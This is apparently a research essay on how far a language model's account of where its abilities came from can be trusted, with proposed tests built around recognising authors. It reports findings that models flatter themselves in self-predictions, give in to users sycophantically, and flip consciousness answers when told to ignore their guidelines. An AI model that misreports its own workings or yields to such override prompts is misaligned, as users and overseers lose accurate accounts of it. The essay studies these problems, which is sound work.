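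Developers of much larger models do train self-descriptions on purpose. In an account of how it trains Claude's character, Anthropic says it has previously trained models explicitly to say that they are not sentient or to avoid the subject. In the character training described there, the only material that directly addressed sentience said that such questions are difficult and uncertain. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write further training data. These examples show that a company can teach a model how to talk about itself, but not that any company has taught one to say its skills emerged.

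Differences between finished models also suggest that post-training matters. For *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) held 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each, the model chose a writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it and then answered a survey about the experience. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences or experiences in 5% of its first answers and 85% of its survey answers. Qwen 3.5 models did so in 82–95% of answers at both points, while most models rarely did so at either.

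Companies probably pretrain on much of the same web text, so differences this large are easier to explain by later training. DeTure, who credits Claude as a co-author, goes further and argues that developers are training models to misrepresent themselves. But the study examined only finished models, so it cannot show which training produced the denials or whether they are false.

Šekrst points out that the people who compare answers in preference training cannot see the model's internal states, so they would reward a false denial of consciousness as readily as a true one. They also cannot see how a skill arose. They might prefer the answer "It emerged from my training" because it sounds informed and suitably modest, without knowing whether it is correct.

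### What the question takes for granted

The question "How did you develop your remarkable ability to recognise authors?" assumes that the model has the ability, that it is remarkable, and that the model knows where the ability came from. A cooperative reply accepts all three assumptions and names a cause.

Šekrst's results show how strongly an assumption in the prompt can affect a self-report. The finished OLMo 2 model answered no to 59% of her direct questions, such as "Do you have feelings?" When the prompt first told the model that it was a system with no inner life, it answered no to 92% of the same questions, so the difference must come from the added sentence.

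The wording of a prompt can also reverse the answer. The model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to the plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Asking for one word without hedging produced nine claims of consciousness, compared with two for the plain question, although that request favoured neither answer.

The layout of a chat mattered too. Developers mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and users never see these marks. When Šekrst removed them, the model agreed that it had no inner life only 49% of the time, close to the pretrained model's 54%. Its readiness to go along with the prompt therefore depended partly on signs that it was speaking as an assistant. (The plain text is also unusual input for a chat model, which could explain some of the change.)

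The prompt gave the model no evidence about itself, so this differs from a person changing their account after remembering something new. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a related effect, in which prompts designed to provoke anxiety raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly reversed the increase. A model could produce that result by following associations in its training text.

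Assumptions in a prompt don't always work. Stevens's prompt told Claude that it had identified him before, but some people who used the prompt still needed further prompting to get a guess. And a prompt that assumes an ability has a cause explains only why a model offers some explanation, not why it names training data rather than, say, the cleverness of its design. Explaining that choice requires looking at what the model has learned about language models in general.

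### The answer an outsider would give

Someone who knows how developers make language models, but has never seen this one, could also say that it probably learned to recognise authors from its training text, and would usually be right. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), models seem to describe their own behaviour in much the same way.

Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations. In one, a model answered exam questions and a user then insisted on a different answer. They measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each school subject, then asked it to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. A simple average of how often other models gave in was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and actual rates.

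To test whether a self-description contains anything specific to the model, they also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the correlations between the predictions and the model's measured behaviour. A correlation of 0 means the predictions don't help identify which cases have higher rates, and 1 is perfect. The last column covers the only evaluation of an ability, the model's accuracy in different exam subjects.

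| Basis for the prediction | All nine evaluations | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
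| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The 0.35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging over several models, which cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison checks each model's answers against its own behaviour and against that of the other models. These correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so the models had almost no advantage in describing themselves.

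Self-knowledge could add little on exam accuracy because models largely do worst on the same subjects. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. The lack of a self-advantage is more informative where models differ greatly, such as in how they follow company policy while handling airline bookings.

Naming the model made its answers more flattering. Models given only a description of the situation predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. The three most capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although a small improvement can't be ruled out.

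Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, and they asked models about behaviour, not about where skills came from. But a model's claims about where its skills came from should depend on general knowledge at least as much as its claims about behaviour do, because training leaves it no record of how it acquired them.

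People who learn a little about language models also become more likely to explain the models' behavior by their training data. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students explained why language models sometimes produce false or strange text, before and after a short lesson on how such models learn. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. The students were explaining errors rather than skills, and the lesson had given them a general theory they could apply to any model.

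A model may give the same answer whether it infers it from such a theory or repeats a familiar sentence. If the model learns something unusual about its training, an inferred answer should change to reflect that, but a repeated sentence may not. The existing evidence doesn't settle which of these happens when a model says that a skill emerged, and the answer may vary between models.

### A true answer that says very little

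"It emerged from my training data" is loosely true of nearly everything a language model can do, but it doesn't identify which data, stage of training or mechanism produced the ability. For example, it would fit a model that learned to recognize authors from signed articles, from earlier conversations in which people asked an AI to name an author, or through deliberate practice during post-training.

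The word "emerged" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a skill appeared abruptly or that nobody planned it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists a third use, for internal models of the world that develop from predicting text. It also points out that calling an unplanned capability emergent assumes it was unexpected given the training data. That is hard to establish when the data are so large, and harder for a user who has never seen them.

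Suppose a user wants to know whether the developer deliberately trained a skill. The answer helps only if the model would say something different when the developer had. Bayes' rule makes this precise. *Odds* compare the probabilities of two possibilities, so even odds are 1 to 1. If U means that nobody set out to train the skill, D means that the developer did, and E means that the model says "it emerged", then

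odds of U against D after hearing E = odds before × P(E given U) / P(E given D).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Here are two invented models, and a user who starts with even odds:

| | Says "it emerged" when nobody planned the skill | Says "it emerged" when the developer trained it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that nobody planned it, after hearing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
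| Model A | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Model B | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

Both models give the right explanation for 90% of unplanned skills. But Model A's explanation is almost useless, because the model gives nearly the same one for skills that the developer trained on purpose.

Model A could still look very accurate. Suppose 1,900 of its 2,000 skills were unplanned, and it said "it emerged" for 1,710 of those and for 85 of the other 100. The statement would be true 95.3% of the time, but a user who assumed without asking that every skill was unplanned would be right 95% of the time. A test that only checked whether Model A's statements were true would not show how little they add to that assumption.

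How informative an answer is also depends on what the reader already knows. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applies this standard to models that have learned bad behaviour from narrow sets of examples. An auditor who has those examples can already see, for example, that the recipes contain poisonous ingredients, so a model that reports this adds little. A report of a broader tendency is more useful. In one setting, based on obvious lies, a model specially trained in self-reporting described a broader tendency, such as saying untrue things, in 420 of 500 responses. A rival method produced no such reports in that setting, although it did better in another.

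The equivalent for the origin of a skill would be a more specific answer than "language models learn from text." For example, a model might say, "I probably learned this from book reviews published under the reviewers' names." That could be wrong, but someone with the training data could search for such reviews.

### When a general answer is honest

A model may give a general answer without being evasive. A person who can tell from a friend's voice that something is wrong would probably say they learned this from years of talking to people. They couldn't list the conversations, but nobody would accuse them of making the explanation up. A model may be in the same position if its skill came from a vast number of documents, as Ruis and colleagues' estimates suggest for simple mathematics.

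The problem is how the model presents the answer. Compare two ways that it might explain author recognition:

- "As I was trained on millions of articles, I began to notice how each writer puts sentences together."
- "I have no record of how I learned this. Language models usually pick up such skills from their training text, so that is probably where mine came from."

Both attribute the skill to training text, and both may be right about that. The first sounds like a memory of something the model observed, so a user could reasonably take it as independent evidence. The second is clearly a conclusion from general knowledge, which the user could have reached without asking.

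The careful wording could be a habit from post-training. The finished OLMo 2 hedged in only 12 of 1,250 answers to Šekrst's questions, and she notes that where another assistant does hedge, its developer may have trained it to. So a phrase such as "this is an inference" doesn't prove that the model worked anything out. It is still better to include the phrase, because it gives the user an accurate idea of how much evidence the model has. If a developer did tell the model in its instructions that its post-training had included exercises in naming authors, the model could cite those instructions, and the user would then know which claim to check.

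## How can a model's account of an ability's origin be tested?

An imaginary model that recognises authors might give this account of its ability: "I learned which subjects each writer covers from their signed articles." The account contains two testable claims. The process claim is that the model recognises authors by their subjects, and the origin claim is that it learned those subjects from signed articles. Anyone who can chat with the model can test the process claim, but testing the origin claim usually requires earlier copies of the model or its training text. The procedure below tests both claims, using invented numbers.

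### Does the model have the ability?

Testers first have to show that the skill exists. They could collect ten private passages each from 20 writers who have published a lot and 20 who have published very little, then remove names and personal details. They would enter each passage in a new conversation, with memory, saved preferences and web search turned off. Stevens also changed the name on his account to "Unknown Visitor".

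The prompt can also help the model identify the author. A commenter on Stevens's post reported that Claude recognised the passage immediately when told that it was British, but not otherwise. A long prompt that gets a model to guess might also bias the guess, for example towards people in technical jobs because the prompt mentions science fiction. This risk came up in the comments on *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post about Opus 4.8's failures at the same task. Running the prompt without a passage, as Stevens did, helps to reveal such bias.

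Models also have favourite names, so testers need a guessing baseline. Let qₐ be the share of passages that author a wrote and rₐ the share of the model's answers that name a. If the answers had nothing to do with the passages, the expected share of correct answers would be

q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + q₂₀r₂₀.

With ten passages from each of the 20 well-published writers, every q is 5%. Suppose the model names one of these writers in 80% of its answers and is right 60% of the time (both figures are invented). The baseline is 5% of 80%, or 4%, so favouring certain names can't explain the model's success.

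Including writers who have published little is mainly a way to check for leaks. If the model names many of them correctly, it may have gotten their names from the account or the prompt. A score near zero is consistent with the claim about signed articles, but also with most other origins, because a model can't name people it has never encountered.

### From an account to an experiment

If the model identifies authors by their subject matter, its accuracy should fall sharply when only the subject changes, and much less when only the style changes. Testers should write down these predictions, including the expected effect sizes, before they see any results. The explanation "It emerged from patterns in my training data" is too vague to yield either prediction, but testers can ask the model for something more specific, such as what change to the passage would stop it from recognising the author.

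The rules Karvonen and colleagues used for CHIVE, their system for investigating odd behaviour, are a useful guide to effect sizes. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They left out anything in between. With 30 responses to each version of a prompt, a rate has a standard error of up to about 9 points, so a small change on one passage is very weak evidence that the edit had an effect. A full investigation cost them roughly one or two dollars.

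The safest way to change the subject is to ask the writers for new text on something they have never published about, as Stevens did with jiu-jitsu. The new subject may still overlap with the old ones. For example, a housing columnist's first essay on gardening may discuss planning law. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) warns that texts filed under different topics can share subject matter, which inflates the scores of systems meant to recognise style.

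Style is harder to change on its own. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a system for hiding authorship that summarises a writer's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from about five samples. It can use all four elements or only one, so testers could adapt it to find out which the model relies on.

Crossing the two edits gives four conditions. The invented results show the share of passages for which the model names the right author:

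| | Writer's own style | Changed style |
|---|---|---|
| Usual subject | 60% | 18% |
| New subject | 54% | 4% |

These results fit the model's process claim poorly. A new subject lowers its recognition rate by only 6 points, while a changed style lowers it by 42. Subject does have some influence, because when the style is changed, the model still recognises 18% of passages on the usual subjects but only 4% of those on new ones. It would have been more accurate for the model to say that it relies mostly on style and to a lesser extent on subject.

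### Could an outsider have said the same?

A model's account may correctly predict the results of the edits and still add nothing to what an outsider could work out. To check this, testers can ask another model to explain the same transcript, then compare how well the two accounts predict those results.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide a way to score this comparison. A separate predictor model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how that model will answer a slightly different question. It does this once without an explanation and once with one. The score, *normalised simulatability gain*, is

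(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation's gain is the improvement in accuracy it produces, divided by the largest improvement possible. Suppose a predictor is right about 70% of the edits to the author passages without an explanation, 79% with the model's own account and 78% with the outsider's. The gains are then 0.09/0.30, or 30%, and 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. In this invented example, the self-report is useful, but the outsider's account is nearly as useful.

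The real results were similar. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, changing at most two details of each case. The models' explanations produced gains of 11–37%. When the researchers replaced them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer, the average gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. The researchers interpret this as evidence of privileged access. But the outside models had not been trained on the target's behaviour, and a better-informed outside model might have closed the gap.

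Explanations also misled every predictor in roughly 5–15% of cases. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These gains may not extend to less structured tasks. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations two Qwen models gave before any special training did not help predictors anticipate the odd behaviours that CHIVE had found in answers to open-ended prompts.

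An outsider can sometimes guess the origin of a behaviour, too. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which a tool that puts activations into words had helped to identify the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its fine-tuning data mistakenly paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from descriptions of the behaviour alone. So even a correct and surprisingly specific claim about origin doesn't prove that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks.

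### Suggesting a different origin

Testers can next check whether the account changes with the question. Suppose they ask "Where did this ability come from?" in 50 new conversations, and 46 replies attribute the ability to signed articles. They then ask, "Did this come from exercises in naming authors during post-training?" and 39 of 50 replies attribute it to the exercises. When they suggest transcripts of people asking chatbots to guess authors, 35 of 50 replies attribute it to the transcripts. The account would then depend so much on the suggestion that it would be very weak evidence about the model's training.

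If nearly all the replies still gave signed articles as the origin, the account would be stable, but it could be a stock phrase. Testers should also have the model choose from a list of possible origins in random order, so that the question doesn't steer it towards one of them.

### Testing the training history

None of these steps examines the model's training. To do that, testers can start by comparing the pretrained model, or *base model*, with the finished one. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* proposed doing this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testers would give the base model a blog post followed by "Posted by", and ask the finished model to name the author. If the base model succeeds, pretraining was enough to create the skill. If it fails, the prompt may not have brought out the skill, so testers should try several prompts and make many attempts.

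It helps to compare which authors each version recognises, as well as how many. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared models this way for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. A model's own checkpoint after preference training largely predicted which questions the finished model gave in on. Models with the same base but different post-training were much worse predictors, and the base model was the worst. Post-training can therefore make models with identical pretraining differ in the details of a behaviour.

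If the pretraining text is public, testers can search it for the writers' work, but simple matching produces false matches. When Gu and colleagues checked the context of their matches in nanochat's training text, they found that about a tenth of the questions that had seemed to be answered there were not. Matches on writers' names would need the same check, because people can share a name. Testers should also look for unsigned copies of the writers' work and for transcripts of authorship guessing games, since the model could have learned from either.

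Searching the training text can show what the model could have learned from, but researchers have to remove text and retrain to find out what it needed. They could divide the 20 writers into two groups at random and train one model without the first group's work and another without the second's. Each writer would then be present in one model's training text and missing from the other's, so two training runs would test all 20. To test whether signatures matter, researchers could delete them and keep the articles. If the model still names the writers, it must have connected their style with their names in some other way.

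Small versions of this experiment are practical. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. An author's books can evidently teach a small model that author's style, but these models were not tested on naming an author or choosing from thousands of possible writers. A large model might also learn from sources that a small one can't use, as the translation experiments with PaLM's training text suggest.

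The table puts the tests together. "Chat access" includes access through an API.

| Claim | Prediction | Test and access needed | How to read the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can recognise authors" | Accuracy on private text is well above the guessing baseline | Private passages, with little-published writers as a check. Chat access | Above: the skill is real, unless something leaked. Near the baseline: no evidence of skill, but a refusal or poor prompt could hide it |
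| "I go by subject" | A new subject lowers accuracy more than a new style | Change subject, style and both. Chat access | Subject matters more: supports the claim. Style matters more: the claim names the wrong main cause |
| "I have inside information about this" | The model's account predicts edits better than an outsider's | Give another model the same transcript. Chat access | Better: possible privileged access. Equal: the self-report added nothing |
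| "I know where the skill came from" | The account survives false suggestions | Reword the question and propose rival origins. Chat access | Changes: the question is shaping the account. Stays: it is stable, but may be a stock answer |
| "It came from pretraining" | The base model already has the skill | Compare the base and finished models. Open weights, including the base | Present: pretraining was enough. Absent: try other prompts before crediting post-training |
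| "Signed articles taught me" | The articles are in the data, and removing them lowers accuracy | Search, then remove and retrain. Open data, plus computing power for retraining | Drop: the articles contributed. No drop: they were unnecessary, or other sources replaced them |

Outsiders can run the first four tests on a closed model such as Claude Opus 4.7, and these tests can show that the model is wrong about how it recognises authors. Only Anthropic can run the last two on the model itself.

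### Planting the origin

A more decisive experiment would control how a model learns a skill instead of reconstructing its training history afterward. Researchers would teach several copies of a model the same skill in different, known ways, match their performance, and check whether their accounts of the skill's origin differ accordingly. No published study appears to have done all of this.

For author recognition, researchers could start with an open model and 20 writers it doesn't know, each with an invented pen name:

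- **Copy A** continues pretraining on the writers' signed articles.
- **Copy B** practises on passages paired with the right name.
- **Copy C** guesses from a list of names and receives a reward for each correct guess.
- **Copy D** gets none of this training and serves as a control.

The training must never describe the route. Researchers then ask all the copies the same neutral questions and score the accounts of the first three. Suppose each of these copies credits signed articles in 90% of its answers, practice in 5% and rewards in 5%. Copy A looks excellent, but the average accuracy is (90 + 5 + 5)/3, or 33%, exactly what guessing among three routes would give. If the three copies were instead right 70%, 60% and 65% of the time, their accounts would clearly depend on their training. (These numbers are also invented.)

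Two further controls would help explain a success. Researchers could ask an outside model to identify each copy's route from its behaviour, to test whether the copy's own account contains any information that its behaviour doesn't. They could also train some copies on documents that describe the wrong route. A copy that repeats the false description has learned it from the documents, and would probably have repeated a true one just as readily.

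Parts of this design already exist. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave models the same habits by several routes, including preference training and training on invented documents. One habit was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. Many of these models were built on OLMo2-1B, whose training data are public. The study was about how the training route affects attempts to interpret a model from outside, but its models could also be useful for testing self-reports.

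Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing reports of origin in *DebugLM*. They trained two models on five datasets in two stages, and taught them to label each answer with its source dataset. The labels were right about 96% of the time, but a separate model with only 1 billion weights, trained to identify the dataset from the outputs, was right about 98% of the time. The datasets covered different subjects, so the content of an answer often revealed its source. This is why every copy in the proposed experiment should have the same skill and answer the same questions.

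*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of an answer while keeping the answer the same. Four open models read either a sentence that contained the answer or an irrelevant one, then answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?" They answered "Paris" in both cases, then reported whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. The analysis included only runs in which the answer and the report were initially as expected.

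Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the report. But when the researchers copied the stored activations for the question and answer from one run into another with the same words, every report switched to match the run the activations came from. The reports therefore depended on a trace of the earlier computation. However, the trace may record only that a helpful document was available, not that the model used it. The trace also exists only within a single conversation, so the result doesn't show that models keep a similar trace of their training.

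Studies conflict on whether different training routes to the same ability leave much internal difference for a model to report. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave 20 pairs of small networks different early training, then the same final training. Most pairs came to behave alike but kept measurable internal differences, which persisted even in a test with 50,000 further updates. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared models that had learned to answer in a certain language from supplied answers with models that had learned to do so by imitating the effect of an instruction. Mixing the weights of the two kinds of model in various proportions preserved nearly all of the behaviour, which suggests that these routes, by contrast, led to closely related solutions.

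If the copies fail to report their routes, researchers could train a probe to identify the routes from activations. A probe that succeeds on new copies would show that the activations contain this information but the models don't report it. If the probe also fails, there may be little for the models to report.

Matching the copies' scores is also harder than it sounds. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) uses a simplified equation to explain why:

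output = u · g + v · h.

Suppose a model's output is ug + vh, where g is the value given by a general method, h is the value given by a method that works only on questions like those in training, and u and v are how strongly the model relies on each. On practice questions both methods give the right value, 1, so a copy with invented weights u = 0.9 and v = 0.1 and another with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8 both output 1. On a new kind of question where g is still 1 but h = 0, they output 0.9 and 0.2. Similarly, Copy B in the proposed experiment might have learned to recognise authors only in short exercises. An outsider could then work out how it learned the skill from its poor results on longer texts, so researchers should also match the copies' performance on new subjects, lengths and formats.

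### How the tests can mislead

Changing one thing at a time can miss a real cause if another cause is enough by itself. Suppose the imaginary model could recognise 60% of passages from either subject or style alone. Changing just one would leave its accuracy at 60%, so both would look irrelevant. Only the condition that changes both would show that they matter. Removing a columnist's articles from the training data has the same problem, because the text may survive in reposts and long quotations.

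Edits can also change more than testers intend. A program that rewrites a passage in a new style may also shorten it, remove an informative example or add patterns of its own. One control is to have the same program rewrite the passage while keeping the style. If accuracy falls from 60% to 35% with this control and to 18% with the new style, only the drop from 35% to 18% is evidence about style.

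Karvonen and colleagues used another model to filter out edits that changed several things at once. But Mayne and colleagues warn that changing only one thing at a time can miss how causes combine, and that random insertions produce unnatural text. Mayne and colleagues instead used real cases that differed in one or two features. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the measured benefit of an explanation depends on how researchers construct the edits and on who makes the predictions. Using more than one kind of edit is therefore safer.

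Training a model to give better accounts may teach it what a good account looks like without teaching it which one is true, as apparently happened with the models trained on CHIVE's explanations. If researchers train a model to report the routes of copies A and B, it may name one of those two routes for every copy. The test should therefore include new routes, and copies like D, for which the right answer is that there was no such training.

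*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* also compared reports from successive checkpoints to see whether the reports followed what the model had learned so far or merely identified the dataset. A question can also be worded so that general knowledge about language models is of little help in answering it. In one of their training experiments, Blandfort and Pawar asked a model how many more or fewer times it would answer yes than a typical language model would.

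Finally, asking for a report can change the state the report is supposed to describe. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, such as interest and focus, in eight models. They then had the models rate those states from 0 to 9 during conversations. The rating question shifted the probes' readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the conversation's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. The ratings agreed much better with the readings after the rating question than with those before it.

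For process claims, testers should ask in the same conversation, soon after the model names the author, because a new conversation doesn't contain the activations that produced the guess. They can then show the transcript to the same model in a new conversation and check whether its account is any worse. Origin claims differ because any trace of training must be in the weights, which are the same in every conversation. If a model attributes its ability to signed articles when asked in a chat window and to practice exercises when asked through the API, its training can't explain the difference.
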